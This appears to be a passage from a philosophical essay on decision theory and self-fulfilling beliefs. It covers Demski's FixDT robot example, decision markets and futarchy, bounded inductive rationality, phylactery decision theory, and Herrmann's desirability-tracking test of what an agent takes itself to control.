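| Rival's weight | Fixed points of the overall map | Best credence available | How often the motor then runs |
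| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0, 0.564, 0.936 | 0.936 | 98.8% |
| 0.2 | 0, 0.75 | 0.75 | 84.4% |
| Above 0.2 | 0 | 0 | never |

If the rival starts with a weight of 0.1, the robot adopts a credence of 0.936. The true map then gives the motor a 98.8% chance of running, and the rival gives it 46.8%. If the motor runs and the robot revises the weights by Bayes' theorem, the rival's weight falls to about 0.05, and the robot moves closer to certainty. If the rival starts with a weight of 0.3, the robot has to adopt a credence of 0. Both hypotheses then imply that the motor will stay off, and it does, so the weights never change.

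Even the first robot can get stuck at 0. There is a 1.2% chance that the motor fails to run on the first trial, and that single failure would raise the rival's weight to about 0.84 and keep the robot at 0 from then on. The outcome is worse if the controller runs the motor with exactly the probability the robot assigns. The overall map is then p × (1 − w/2), so 0 is the only fixed point if the rival has any weight.

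FixDT doesn't allow the robot to test the two hypotheses by adopting a credence of 1. If the hypotheses have equal weight, the robot's overall map gives a probability of 0.75 for that credence, so certainty would be overconfident by the robot's own estimate and would violate the epistemic constraint.

One reader of Demski's post doubts that this counts against the theory. If doing a handstand under a full moon with a burning banknote between your toes would bring about utopia, you would never find that out either, and nobody blames decision theory for that. Demski agrees that the cases are alike. He suspects that the difficulty is just how things are, and that it counts against FixDT only in the sense that we would be happier without the difficulty. This concedes too much, at least about motors, because nobody has reason to expect utopia from a handstand, whereas a robot that can't learn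 that it controls its own motor has failed at the task its theory was meant to explain.

The same reader suggests looking for repelling fixed points indirectly. If the robot finds that outcomes push its credence down at 0.45 and up at 0.55, and the map is continuous, there must be a fixed point in between. Demski answers that a hypothesis gains nothing on average by holding the robot at such a point, so the hypothesis will eventually lose its influence. The reader replies that a rival hypothesis which denies the fixed point will make a wrong prediction there and lose weight. This reply applies to the robot, because at a credence of 0.5 the motor runs half the time, as the true map implies, while the rival implies a quarter. If the robot could reach 0.5 and stay there, the evidence would favor the true map, but the rival's weight may prevent this.

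Demski says he is giving reasons for pessimism, not a proof that learning is impossible, and he invites readers to change his assumptions and find a way for an agent to learn.

### Bending the motor or the forecast

Whether a fixed point is attracting depends on how the controller is built. Suppose the motor runs with probability ½ + ½(2p − 1)³. The fixed points are still 0, 0.5 and 1, but at a credence of p = 0.9 the motor runs only 75.6% of the time. Now 0.5 is attracting and the other two are repelling. The robot could therefore learn to be undecided, but not to turn the motor reliably on or off.

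An engineer could instead build what Demski calls a friendly actuator, which shifts the agent's credence towards success and acts on the result. Suppose the controller moves the credence p a fifth of the way towards 1, so that the motor runs with probability 0.2 + 0.8p. This map's only fixed point is 1, which is attracting. A robot that gave equal weight to this map and a rival hypothesis, under which the motor runs with probability p/2, would have a credence of about 0.29. The motor would then run about 43% of the time, compared with 14% under the rival hypothesis, so the rival would soon lose its weight.

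Demski objects that part of the decision now has to be built into the actuator. It has to be set up to favour running because the robot prefers running, and someone would have to reset it if the robot came to prefer silence. The more the actuator favours good outcomes, the more of them the robot can learn to bring about, so the engineer may as well have the actuator pick the best act given the robot's beliefs, which is classical decision theory again. The remedy also leaves the robot with a single fixed point, so the robot doesn't control its motor on the self-consistent-belief account.

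The other way to favour success is to shift the credence itself. Demski takes this idea from active inference, a theory in neuroscience that treats perception and movement as one process that makes predictions and sensations match. On this theory, an organism moves by predicting that it will move, and its beliefs lean towards the outcomes it favours. FixDT shares the idea that an agent acts by predicting its action, but not the idea that its beliefs lean towards the outcomes it favours.

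In the news network story, the executives ask the reporters to publish 10% less than their honest forecast. If there were 100 runs last week, the reporters publish 90, and 94.5 occur. The next week they publish about 85, and about 89 occur. The number of runs now halves about every 12 weeks, and zero has become an attracting fixed point.

Demski's first complaint is that a number adjusted in this way is no longer a probability. An agent who stops trying to be accurate has given up the reason for using probabilities. The complaint has less force against the network than it might seem, because runs exceed the published figure by 5% under either policy. The shaded forecasts are therefore proportionally no less accurate than the honest ones, and the absolute error shrinks as the runs do.

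His other, more damaging objection is that viewers may notice the policy and correct for it. If they read 90 as 100, they behave as they did before and 105 runs occur, so the published figure is further from the truth than it was without shading. Shading works only if the world reacts to the shaded number, and Demski doesn't think an agent can count on that.

Suppose the robot gives equal weight to the true map and the rival, then takes the credence its overall map returns and shifts it a fifth of the way towards 1. With the majority controller, the only credence it can then settle on is 0.5. The motor runs half the time, as the true map implies, so the rival loses weight. Once the rival has lost enough, the robot's credence rises to 1, where the shift has no effect and the credence is accurate. Active inference could therefore teach the robot to use its motor, though some of its credences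 would be inaccurate while it learns. The method is much less promising for controlling an audience, which, unlike a motor, may second-guess the number it reads.

### Actions nobody takes

Economists have met a version of the robot's difficulty in designing markets. Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 using traders' estimates of what would follow from each possible decision to advise on that decision, and he soon named the application to government "futarchy". For example, a town might open one market on average income if it builds a bridge and another on average income if it runs a ferry, then choose the option whose market has the higher price. The town cancels all bets in the other market and returns the money.

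A comment in the forum discussion *futarchy fix* describes how a rich trader could exploit this. She bets heavily that the bridge would be a disaster. The price falls, the town runs the ferry instead, and she gets her money back and can do the same next year. The same commenter says this problem is why an agent takes $5 when it could have taken $10. If one influential trader inside the agent bets that the $10 would be worthless, the agent never takes it, so the trader never loses money on the bet. The rival hypothesis p/2 survives in the robot for the same reason.

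Hanson discusses a different problem in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*. Prices can be biased if traders set them before officials learn something that may influence the decision. Suppose the town would build the bridge only if it discovered that the ferry port was collapsing. Traders might then expect low income given a bridge, even if the bridge would raise income, because the decision to build would be evidence that the port was collapsing. This is the umbrella problem again, since the price reflects what a decision is evidence for as well as what it causes.

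According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), a rule that always selects the option with the best forecast sometimes fails to reward forecasters for honesty. The usual remedy is to give every option some chance of selection. If the town picks the less promising option with probability 0.05, it can multiply the rewards for forecasts about that option by 20, so that forecasters have as much reason to forecast it carefully as the other. But the town must then sometimes choose the option with the worse forecast. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) tries to avoid this problem by asking for forecasts about a proxy, so that the choice need not be random.

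Random selection can also teach an agent the causal reading of control, even when acting on it leaves her with less money. Suppose she plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly. She nearly always takes one box, but once in a hundred rounds a device makes her take both, and the predictor can't foresee when. In those rounds he has filled the opaque box as usual, so she gets $1,001,000 and learns that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more, as the causal reading implies. If she then starts taking both regularly, the predictor notices and stops putting the million in the box. But when she experiments with taking only the opaque box, she finds it empty, so she still concludes that she should take both.

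Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, describe an agent that tests options by choosing them. Demski calls this design a decision market too, and thinks it may be the best remedy for the problem of untaken actions. The agent faces a long series of decisions and keeps a collection of hypotheses. For each decision, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. One way to build such an agent is to hold an auction every round:

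1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth.
2. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends.
3. The winning hypothesis pays what it promised and receives the actual reward.
4. Every hypothesis receives a small allowance. The total paid out per round shrinks towards zero, but each hypothesis's allowance adds up without limit over time.

A hypothesis that breaks its promises goes broke. Because of the allowances, the agent can't for ever ignore a hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent expects to get. Suppose the agent usually takes $5. The hypothesis that recommends the $10 bill and promises $10 will eventually win a round, keep its promise and go on winning. A hypothesis that the $10 is worthless can't prevent this, because low promises don't win auctions. A pessimist could block an option in the town's market, but here she can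 only decline to recommend it.

The theory assigns no reward to options the agent doesn't take. Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate this with a case much like Death in Damascus. The first option gives a certain reward of ½. The second gives 1 if the agent's program takes the first option on this very problem, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew everything about its own program could not choose well, since it would always foresee that the option it was about to reject was better. Their agent occasionally takes the second option, gets 0, and learns to take the first in nearly every round. A causal theorist would say that in each of those rounds it could have had 1 by taking the second option, but the agent never observes a reward of 1.

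For the same reason, the agent learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem. When it tests a hypothesis that recommends one box, a predictor who knows its program foresees the test and fills the box. Oesterheld and colleagues say that their agents generally agree with evidential decision theory in such cases. So an agent that learns from its own deliberate choices comes to treat the million as under its control, while one that learns from a random device comes to treat it as fixed. Both learn from accurate observations, and more rounds would not give either agent evidence that the other was right.

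Demski said that nobody had shown that agents would learn to cooperate by choosing linked beliefs. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a related result about pairs of their agents that repeatedly face a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, with each agent trying only to do well in the current round. Some such pairs learn to cooperate almost all the time, but the theorem does not guarantee that every pair will.

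These guarantees hold only in the long run, and an agent that must keep testing generous promises will sometimes test a dangerous one, which could destroy it before then. The method also does not transfer easily to FixDT, and Demski has no specific proposal for combining them. An agent can test a recommendation just by acting on it, but to test a credence of 1, the robot would have to be certain that the motor will run while its own map returns 0.75.

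### Beginning with the hopeful hypotheses

Another reader of Demski's post thinks Demski gives up too soon, arguing that an agent allowed to choose only attracting fixed points can learn which part of the world it controls. The reader's example has two systems, which we can think of as lamps, and the agent wants both on. It believes that one lamp responds to its credences and the other behaves like a fair coin, but it doesn't know which is which. The responsive lamp comes on with probability ½ + ½∛(2x − 1), where x is the agent's credence that it will.

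With equal weight on the two hypotheses, the agent can adopt a credence of about 0.68 that each lamp will come on. The responsive lamp then comes on about 85% of the time and the other one half the time, so the agent can soon tell from the record which is which. Once the agent gives the correct hypothesis 90% of the weight, its credence for the responsive lamp is about 0.93, and that lamp comes on 97% of the time. If the response were ½ + ½(2x − 1)³ instead, the only credence the agent could adopt would be 0.5. Both lamps would then come on half the time, and the agent would not learn which one is responsive.

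This succeeds, but the agent starts out sure that it controls one of the lamps. If we add the hypothesis p/2 as a rival to the true map of the responsive lamp, the same trap appears. The more helpful response makes the trap harder to fall into, because p/2 now needs more than 40% of the weight to remove every fixed point except 0, compared with 20% for the majority controller.

A proposal called phylactery decision theory deals with the trap by having the agent start with the most optimistic view of its own powers. As with the simplest of Demski's motors, a mechanism produces each output with the probability the agent assigns to it. The agent believes its outputs will be whatever some ordinary decision theory, such as evidential decision theory, would recommend, and the mechanism makes that belief true.

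The agent needn't know which events are its outputs. It begins with a list of candidates and gives most of its credence to the hypothesis that all of them will turn out as the decision theory recommends. It gives a small credence ε to each hypothesis on which one candidate is an exception, about ε² to those with two exceptions, and so on. Suppose the candidates are a robot's left motor, its right motor and the weather, and the robot wants both motors to run and the weather to be dry. It expects all three. The motors run because it expects them to, but sooner or later it rains, and the robot drops every hypothesis on which the weather does as it wishes. The hypothesis that it controls the two motors remains. Because the robot started with a high credence that its motors would run, it never gets stuck at a credence of 0.

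A reader objects that this method ranks hypotheses by how much control they imply, not by how good their results would be, so the agent may not reach the best self-fulfilling belief. Suppose a landlord lets a robot run the heating if it expects to run it, and sends a competent engineer if it expects not to. Either expectation would come true, and the engineer might keep the house warmer. But the robot would first try expecting to run the heating, because that implies more control, and would have no reason to change its belief once it came true.

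The proposal's author, who calls it a hack, replies that the agent could rank the hypotheses by how good a world they describe. It would start by believing the best one, move to the next best when the evidence went against it, and stop at the first one that its belief made true. But there may be too many wonderful, unattainable worlds to rule out, and an agent that expects each of them in turn will predict ordinary events badly in the meantime. The author suggests giving less credence to more complicated hypotheses as well as to those that describe worse worlds, but doesn't know how to weigh complexity against goodness.

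## Reading control off an agent's attitudes

Phylactery decision theory assumes that a robot's outputs are the events that turn out as its decision theory recommends. Herrmann (2023), in *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, builds on a similar idea a test that uses an agent's credences and desirabilities to find the partitions she takes herself to control. Roughly, she takes herself to control a partition if her credences in its members follow their desirability, so that when she learns that one member is better, she becomes more confident that it will come true. Herrmann calls this desirability tracking.

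The test shows what an agent believes she controls, which may differ from what she does control. A man who believes he can change the weather by wishing could pass the test for the weather without controlling it.

### Richness and austerity

Herrmann wants a model in which an agent can see herself both as part of nature and as someone who makes decisions. He sets two requirements. Richness requires the model to cover everything the agent reasons about, including herself and her own acts. Austerity requires it to leave out anything she is certain won't happen.

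Savage's theory meets neither requirement. It isn't rich enough, because it gives the agent no credences about her own acts. It also requires her to rank acts that she thinks nobody could perform, such as one that leads to thermonuclear war if a coin lands heads and to fine weather if it lands tails. Frank Ramsey's earlier theory also requires such rankings. Jeffrey complained that to take such an act seriously, the agent would have to change her mind about what causes wars and weather.

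In Jeffrey's own theory, the agent only has to consider propositions she can form with "and", "or" and "not", and each proposition keeps the probability she already gives it. These probabilities can affect her preferences. Suppose she would rather receive a billion dollars than have fine weather next week. She may still prefer "war or fine weather" to "war or a billion dollars". Fine weather is common, so if the first proposition is true, the weather will probably be fine. A gift of a billion dollars is even less likely than a war, so if the second is true, there will probably be a war.

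Herrmann thinks Jeffrey's theory is austere and nearly rich enough. But it doesn't represent how an agent works out what her options are, although Jeffrey counted this as part of deliberation. Desirability tracking is meant to represent this process.

One commenter on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* objects that something with probability 0 can still be possible. Each exact value of a physical constant may have probability 0, yet the constant has one of those values. The objection is fair for physical constants but matters less for acts, since an agent usually has only a few to consider.

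### Hyperion and Artemis

Herrmann takes his main example from Keats's unfinished poem *Hyperion*. Hyperion, the old god of the sun, is deciding whether to fight the young Apollo. He thinks the fight is worth having if Apollo is alone, but not if Apollo's sister Artemis joins in. He can ask the prophetess Phoebe, who never lies but may ignore him. If she ignores him, he will fight.

Suppose, for illustration, that Hyperion gives a probability of 0.4 to Artemis's joining in, and thinks there is a 0.5 chance that Phoebe will tell him what Artemis will do, whatever that is. Fighting Apollo alone is worth 10, fighting both −10, and not fighting 0. The last column of the table is for a less reliable Hyperion, who can only try to do what he thinks best.

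| What happens | Probability | Chance he fights (full control) | Chance he fights (trying) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artemis joins, Phoebe tells him | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Artemis joins, Phoebe ignores him | 0.2 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Artemis stays away, Phoebe tells him | 0.3 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Artemis stays away, Phoebe ignores him | 0.3 | 1 | 0.9 |

Let L(E) be the event that the agent learns E and nothing else relevant. Herrmann assumes that she learns only truths. A partition is strongly desirability tracking if, for each member A, there is some E that she might learn such that:

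1. Given E, A is more desirable than any other member: U(A | E) > U(B | E).
2. Given that she learns E, her credence in A is 1: P(A | L(E)) = 1.

There must also be nothing she might learn that meets the first condition for some member but fails the second.

For not fighting, E is "Artemis joins". Given E, fighting is worth −10 and not fighting is worth 0. If Artemis joins, Hyperion learns this only half the time, so P(no fight | Artemis joins) = 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. But P(no fight | Hyperion learns that Artemis joins) = 1.

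For fighting, Herrmann takes E to be a tautology, which is all that Hyperion learns if Phoebe ignores him. "Artemis stays away" would not work as E, because Hyperion always fights when she stays away, so not fighting would have probability 0 and no desirability to compare. With no further information, fighting has a desirability of 5, because Artemis joins in only a quarter of the cases in which he fights. That is higher than 0, and he is sure to fight if Phoebe ignores him, so the partition passes.

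The test distinguishes learning E from E's being true because events can be correlated with what is desirable without the agent doing anything. Suppose Apollo refuses to fight in front of his sister Artemis, and Hyperion would also prefer not to fight if she came. Hyperion's credence that there will be no fight is then higher given that Artemis comes. But it is no higher given that he has learned she is coming than given that she comes. Comparing P(A | L(E)) with P(A | E) separates the effect of his learning E from the effect of E itself.

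The walker from the umbrella example fails the test for rain. If she learns that her coat leaks, a dry day becomes more important to her, but she doesn't become any more confident of having one.

Herrmann argues that an agent who is unsure what she will do must think she might still learn something that would change how she ranks her options. If Hyperion had to act at once, he would know which option he preferred and would be certain to take it. An unfinished calculation can leave him just as unsure as missing information from outside.

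### Trying

Jeffrey noted that sometimes an agent can shift the probabilities of a partition's members but cannot make any of them certain. When the partition has just one good member and one bad one, he called this trying to make the good one true. Herrmann's weak condition for two options therefore requires only that A become more probable: P(A | L(E)) > P(A | E).

The less reliable Hyperion meets this condition. His credence that he won't fight is 0.45 given that Artemis joins (the average of 0.8 and 0.1), and 0.8 given that he learns she is joining. His credence that he will fight is 0.775 overall and 0.9 if Phoebe ignores him.

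The condition is stricter than it needs to be. It requires good news to make him more likely to fight, so he would fail it if hearing that Artemis would stay away left his chance of fighting at 0.9, the same as when Phoebe ignores him. It seems odd to require this for him to count as controlling whether he fights. Replacing "greater than" with "at least as great as" for some of the possible lessons would avoid this problem.

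With three or more options, raising the probability of the best one can still lower the expected value. Suppose the options are worth 10, 8 and −100, and their probabilities change from 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The expected value then falls from −2.2 to −23.6. Herrmann therefore adds that learning E must not raise the probability of any other option.

His most general condition, blackbox desirability promotion, doesn't mention options. It is for an agent who expects to make things better by learning but can't say how. It requires U(L(E)) > U(E), which means that learning E is worth more to her than E's merely being true. The reliable Hyperion expects −5 if Artemis joins, since half the time he fights them both, but 0 if he learns that she is joining.

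Herrmann says that all his tracking conditions imply this one, but Hyperion's case is an exception. Before he asks Phoebe, he expects 4. If she ignores him, he expects only 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, so learning nothing is bad news. The condition needs an exemption for that case, and it should also allow ties, because hearing that Artemis will stay away is no better than her staying away. Even with these changes, meeting the condition would not show that an agent has control because, as Herrmann points out, someone who simply enjoyed knowing things would also meet it.

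### No control in a single world

In any single possible world, Artemis either joins or doesn't, Phoebe speaks or doesn't, and Hyperion fights or doesn't, so none of these events can vary with another. The figures of 0.5 and 1 arise only because Hyperion considers several worlds possible and divides his credence among them. On Herrmann's account, control is therefore a feature of an agent's uncertainty rather than of any single world.

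He compares this with Bruno de Finetti's treatment of chance, which Skyrms developed. Suppose someone's credences about a series of coin tosses depend only on the number of heads, not their order. De Finetti proved that she will reason as if the coin had a definite but unknown chance of landing heads. He concluded that we needn't suppose the world contains chances in addition to such credences. Herrmann similarly thinks we needn't suppose that Hyperion could have done otherwise in the very same world.

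Hyperion can therefore pass the test while believing that the past determines everything he does. He doesn't also have to control what settles his act, so the test doesn't depend on the source requirement.

It also means that two people can disagree about what Hyperion controls without either being wrong about the facts. An onlooker who knows what Phoebe will say is already certain whether Hyperion will fight, so his learning can't change the onlooker's credences. Taylor found the same relativism in her account of action and thought it a drawback.

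Herrmann treats the test much as epistemologists treat a principle called reflection. According to reflection, if you expect to learn rationally, your credence today should equal the average of the credences you expect to have tomorrow. If it is 0.6 today and you are sure it will be 0.9 tomorrow, you don't expect to learn rationally. But your credences could satisfy reflection by accident, even if you don't expect to learn rationally. Similarly, if Hyperion's credences failed to track desirability, this would suggest that he didn't take himself to have control. Herrmann leaves open whether passing the test is enough to show that he does, though he goes on to use the test as if it were.

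### Can she predict what she is deciding?

Desirability tracking requires agents to have credences about their own acts, which Levi and Spohn think a deliberating agent can't have. Philosophers call this view "deliberation crowds out prediction".

One of Spohn's arguments assumes that the odds at which a person will bet reveal her credence. Suppose a walk is worth $5 to someone and staying in is worth $8. She will accept any bet on her walking that gains her more than $3, because she can take the bet and then walk. She will pay $1 for a ticket that returns $5 if she walks, or $16 for one that returns $20. Those prices would normally indicate credences of at least 0.2 and 0.8. But she will refuse a ticket that costs one cent and returns $2.01, which would normally be attractive to anyone with a credence above 0.005. Her bets depend only on how much she stands to gain, so they don't reveal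 a credence in walking.

Levi used bets to argue that an agent's credence that she will perform a given act must be 0 or 1. If she could set a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 when she performs her preferred act, she would set it at $1, because she can make sure it pays.

The philosophers Wlodek Rabinowicz and Alan Hájek reply that offering her a bet changes the confidence the bet is supposed to measure. Before anyone offers her the ticket, she may be confident that she will stay in. The offer gives her a reason to walk, and so makes her more likely to. Herrmann adds that this is a case of desirability tracking, since the offer is one of the things she might learn. Rabinowicz also argues that Spohn's reasoning proves too much. It would apply equally to a walk next month, but people who deny that she can predict her present choice usually accept that she can predict her future ones.

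Spohn also argues that credences about acts have no use, because an agent will choose the act she likes best however probable she thinks it is. Rabinowicz suggests one modest use, since she might spend less time thinking about options she is unlikely to take. Joyce gives them a larger role. He thinks an agent controls an act only if a decision to perform it would cause it to happen, and that she can't have the beliefs this requires without also having credences about the act. Herrmann similarly argues that we need an agent's credences about acts to find out which propositions describe her acts.

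In his lectures, Joyce treats these credences during deliberation as predictions. He assumes that an agent who learns that an act is better than her current prospects becomes more motivated to perform it, and that she is likely to do what she is most motivated to do. Her credences would then track desirability, at least roughly. Joyce also connects how an agent revises these credences with views about free will. Suppose Mary is deciding whether to shoot Alfred and knows that only 10% of people without the lesion shoot. If she thinks her own inclination makes her more likely to shoot whether or not she has the lesion, Joyce says, she seems to have a libertarian conception of free will. If she thinks she is no exception to the 10%, she seems to be a compatibilist, who thinks a free act can have causes outside the agent's control.

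Levi's most serious argument doesn't depend on bets, though he often used them to support it too. He says a rule of rational choice should be able to rule out something the agent could do. Suppose Hyperion has heard that Artemis is coming, knows that not fighting is best, and is certain that he will choose rationally. His credence that he will fight is then 0. If an act with a credence of 0 is no longer open to him, fighting is not an option, and the rule has nothing to rule out. Frederic Schick showed that the problem arises even if Hyperion doesn't believe he is rational. If he knows how he chooses, well or badly, he can work out his choice in advance and has none left to make.

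Hájek denies that fighting would no longer be open to him. He says you can be certain that you will choose the red wine and still be able to choose the white. Joyce explains how this might be possible by distinguishing two reasons for certainty. If a woman is certain that she won't leave a room because somebody has locked the door, leaving is not open to her. If she is certain only because she has decided to stay, nothing outside her prevents her from changing her mind, and if she did, she would lose her evidence that she would stay.

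Herrmann objects that she has no use for this extra power. If she thinks she might change her mind, she shouldn't be certain that she will stay. If she is certain she won't change it, the power makes no difference to anything she expects to happen. Representing the power in the model would therefore violate austerity, just as leaving out her acts violates richness.

This is why Herrmann places himself between the two camps. He agrees with Levi that once an agent has finished deliberating and is about to act, she gives her act a credence of 1 and has no choice left. Before that, she can give it a lower credence, because she might still learn something relevant. Her learning makes good outcomes more likely, and Herrmann thinks this is enough for a modest kind of agency. In Levi's terms, she is a rational automaton rather than a rational agent. Liu and Price also look for common ground in *Heart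 of DARCness*. They propose a valid core for the claim that deliberation crowds out prediction, and argue that some apparent disputes about it come from terminology.

Herrmann's position accounts for the locked door better than one might expect. Once the woman has decided to stay, her credence that she will leave is 0 whether or not the door is locked. But the two cases differ in her uncertainty before she decided, when learning that the building was on fire would have raised that credence if the door was unlocked but not if it was locked.

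Herrmann has a harder time making sense of criticism of a choice. Suppose someone must enter one of two rooms without knowing which contains $100, picks the empty one, and says she should have picked the other. Herrmann thinks the useful part of this remark is about similar choices she may face later, since she can learn something about the next pair of rooms from what she found. But people also regret choices they will never face again, such as selling a family house. In the discussion of *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, one of the post's authors concedes that not every remark about what might have been can be reinterpreted this way.

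Austerity may have another drawback. *Deference and Decision*, a paper listed on PhilPeople, considers a similar principle, that an agent should never assess her options by the value of events inconsistent with her evidence. The paper adds a second principle, that if she knows what a better-informed version of herself would do, she should do the same now. It proves that no decision theory can satisfy both principles and also agree with evidential and causal decision theory wherever those two agree.

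### A servant and a seer

Suppose Hyperion doesn't decide whether to fight. His servant listens at the door when he talks to Phoebe. If she says that Artemis is joining, the servant locks the gate before Hyperion can act. Otherwise the servant drives him out to battle. Hyperion knows this. His credence that there will be no fight if Artemis joins is still 0.5, and it is still 1 if he learns that she is joining. All the numbers are the same as in his original case, so he passes the test.

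Or suppose nobody does anything today. Yesterday, a seer foresaw exactly what Phoebe would tell Hyperion. If she was going to say that Artemis would join, the seer chained the gate. Otherwise, the seer arranged for the fight to take place whatever Hyperion did. The numbers are again the same.

Hyperion does not seem to control the fight through his servant the way someone controls a room's temperature through a thermostat, because he has no intention of using his servant. Similarly, in Kelley's example of the obliging doctor, the patient controls her kick only if she intends to kick by means of the doctor's hammer. The problem is clearer in Hieronymi's example, where neuroscientists promise that the chip won't make you think or do anything highly unusual or out of character. If they always made you do what you had just learned was better, your credences would track desirability perfectly,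 but the neuroscientists would be in control, so tracking does not seem to be sufficient for control.

Herrmann considers two ways to strengthen the test. One is to require that an agent's credences in her options be independent of everything in the past. This draws on Ramsey's view that an agent can't treat her choice as evidence about the past while she is deciding. The requirement would exclude the seer, because in that story the absence of a fight is evidence of what he did yesterday. Herrmann thinks it is much too restrictive, and cites Ahmed's arguments against Ramsey's view.

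Hyperion's original case supports Herrmann. Suppose Artemis decided yesterday whether to join. Hyperion's credence that she decided to join is 0.4, but it is 1 given that he doesn't fight, since he holds back only if Phoebe tells him that Artemis is joining. Under Ramsey's requirement, he would therefore not control whether he fights. One could apply the requirement only after he has heard from Phoebe, when his act would give him no new evidence about Artemis. But by then he is certain what he will do, so the partition no longer passes the original test.

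The other way is to use causal probabilities. We ask how probable it would be that there is no fight if we made Hyperion learn that Artemis is joining while holding fixed whatever his learning does not affect. This replaces the question of how confident he is that there will be no fight, given that he learns Artemis is joining.

| Who settles whether there is a fight | No fight, given that Artemis joins | No fight, given that he learns it | No fight, if we made him learn it |
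| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hyperion decides | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| The servant acts on what Hyperion hears | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| The seer arranged it yesterday | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |

In the seer's case, making Hyperion learn about Artemis today does not change yesterday's arrangements, and the probability that the seer chained the gate was 0.2. The causal version therefore gives Hyperion no control over the fight, while the original version, which uses conditional probabilities, gives him control. An evidential theorist may prefer the original version for that reason, but even someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem could hesitate to call this control, because Hyperion makes no choice and his learning is only a sign of what the seer did.

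The causal version doesn't exclude the servant, because what Hyperion learns causes the servant to lock the gate. To exclude the servant, we have to ask what would happen if Hyperion learned that Artemis was joining and decided to fight anyway. If Hyperion has control, there would be a fight, but if the servant does, the gate would be locked. Joyce's condition requires this kind of information, since it concerns what a decision would cause. But Hyperion is certain he would never make that decision, so austerity removes it from the model.

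### Control the test misses

The test can also miss control that an agent has. It requires that, for each option, the agent might learn something that would make that option the best one. A loving father may be sure that nothing he could learn would make it better to harm his child. By the test, he doesn't take himself to control whether he harms the child. Herrmann would say that the father faces no decision, which is reasonable, because the father has nothing to deliberate about. It is less plausible that he has no control. The test has the same problem with the robot that always wants its motor running, since nothing the robot might learn would make silence better.

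In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, nothing could make an empty box better than a full one, so the contents of the box fail the test whichever theory the agent follows. This failure doesn't show whether she takes herself to control them. To find out, we would have to add something she might learn that would make her want the box to be empty.

On Herrmann's account, an agent also doesn't control options that are exactly tied, because control requires one option to be strictly better. When an agent just picks between tied options, Herrmann treats the pick as something that happens to her, and he suggests combining the options into one. The woman in Damascus would then control neither going nor staying once her deliberation had settled.

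A different difficulty arises if Hyperion is more cautious, so that fighting both gods is worth −20 instead of −10. If Phoebe ignores him, fighting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so he doesn't fight. He fights only if she tells him that Artemis will stay away. He seems to control whether he fights just as much as before, but he fails the test. Because he fights only when it is safe, the desirability of fighting, with no further information, is 10, and that of not fighting is 0. So when Phoebe ignores him and he learns only the tautology, fighting ranks higher, yet he doesn't fight.

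The test goes wrong because he would fight only if he had heard from Phoebe, and the desirability of fighting includes that good news. In the same way, the walker's decision to leave her umbrella gained value from being a sign of dry weather. Ranking the options given that Phoebe has ignored him doesn't solve the problem, because he is then certain not to fight, so the desirability of fighting is undefined in Jeffrey's framework.

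Herrmann leaves open whether a causal version of the test should use causal values as well as causal probabilities. The cautious Hyperion's case seems to require causal values. If we suppose that he fights and hold Artemis's plans fixed, fighting has the correct value of −2 when Phoebe ignores him. For the general framework, Herrmann favours Joyce's method of imaging, which moves the probability of each possible world to the most similar world in which the supposed act occurs. On Herrmann's reading, Joyce's method supposes only acts with positive probability, which keeps it reasonably austere. But the cautious Hyperion's model contains no world in which he fights and Artemis joins in. The most similar world in which he fights is one where she stays away, so imaging still gives fighting a value of 10.

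The causal calculation for the seer has the same problem. It supposes that Hyperion learns Artemis is joining although the seer didn't chain the gate, and Hyperion is certain that this combination won't happen. In the discussion of *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, one of its authors says that some versions of causal theory would conflict with a strong reading of austerity. According to a closing note to the post, Herrmann thinks the usual Jeffrey framework needs something more to represent how an agent comes to see herself as having control.

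One remedy is to let the agent be slightly unsure of herself and those around her. If the cautious Hyperion thinks there is one chance in a thousand that he will lose his temper and fight when Phoebe ignores him, fighting in that case has a defined desirability of −2. If he thinks he might hear that Artemis is joining and decide to fight anyway, his credence about what would follow shows whether he or the servant is in charge. If the seer is right only 99% of the time, there are worlds in which the gate is open when Hyperion learns about Artemis, and the causal calculation can use them. These possibilities are unlikely, but Hyperion takes them seriously, so austerity allows them.
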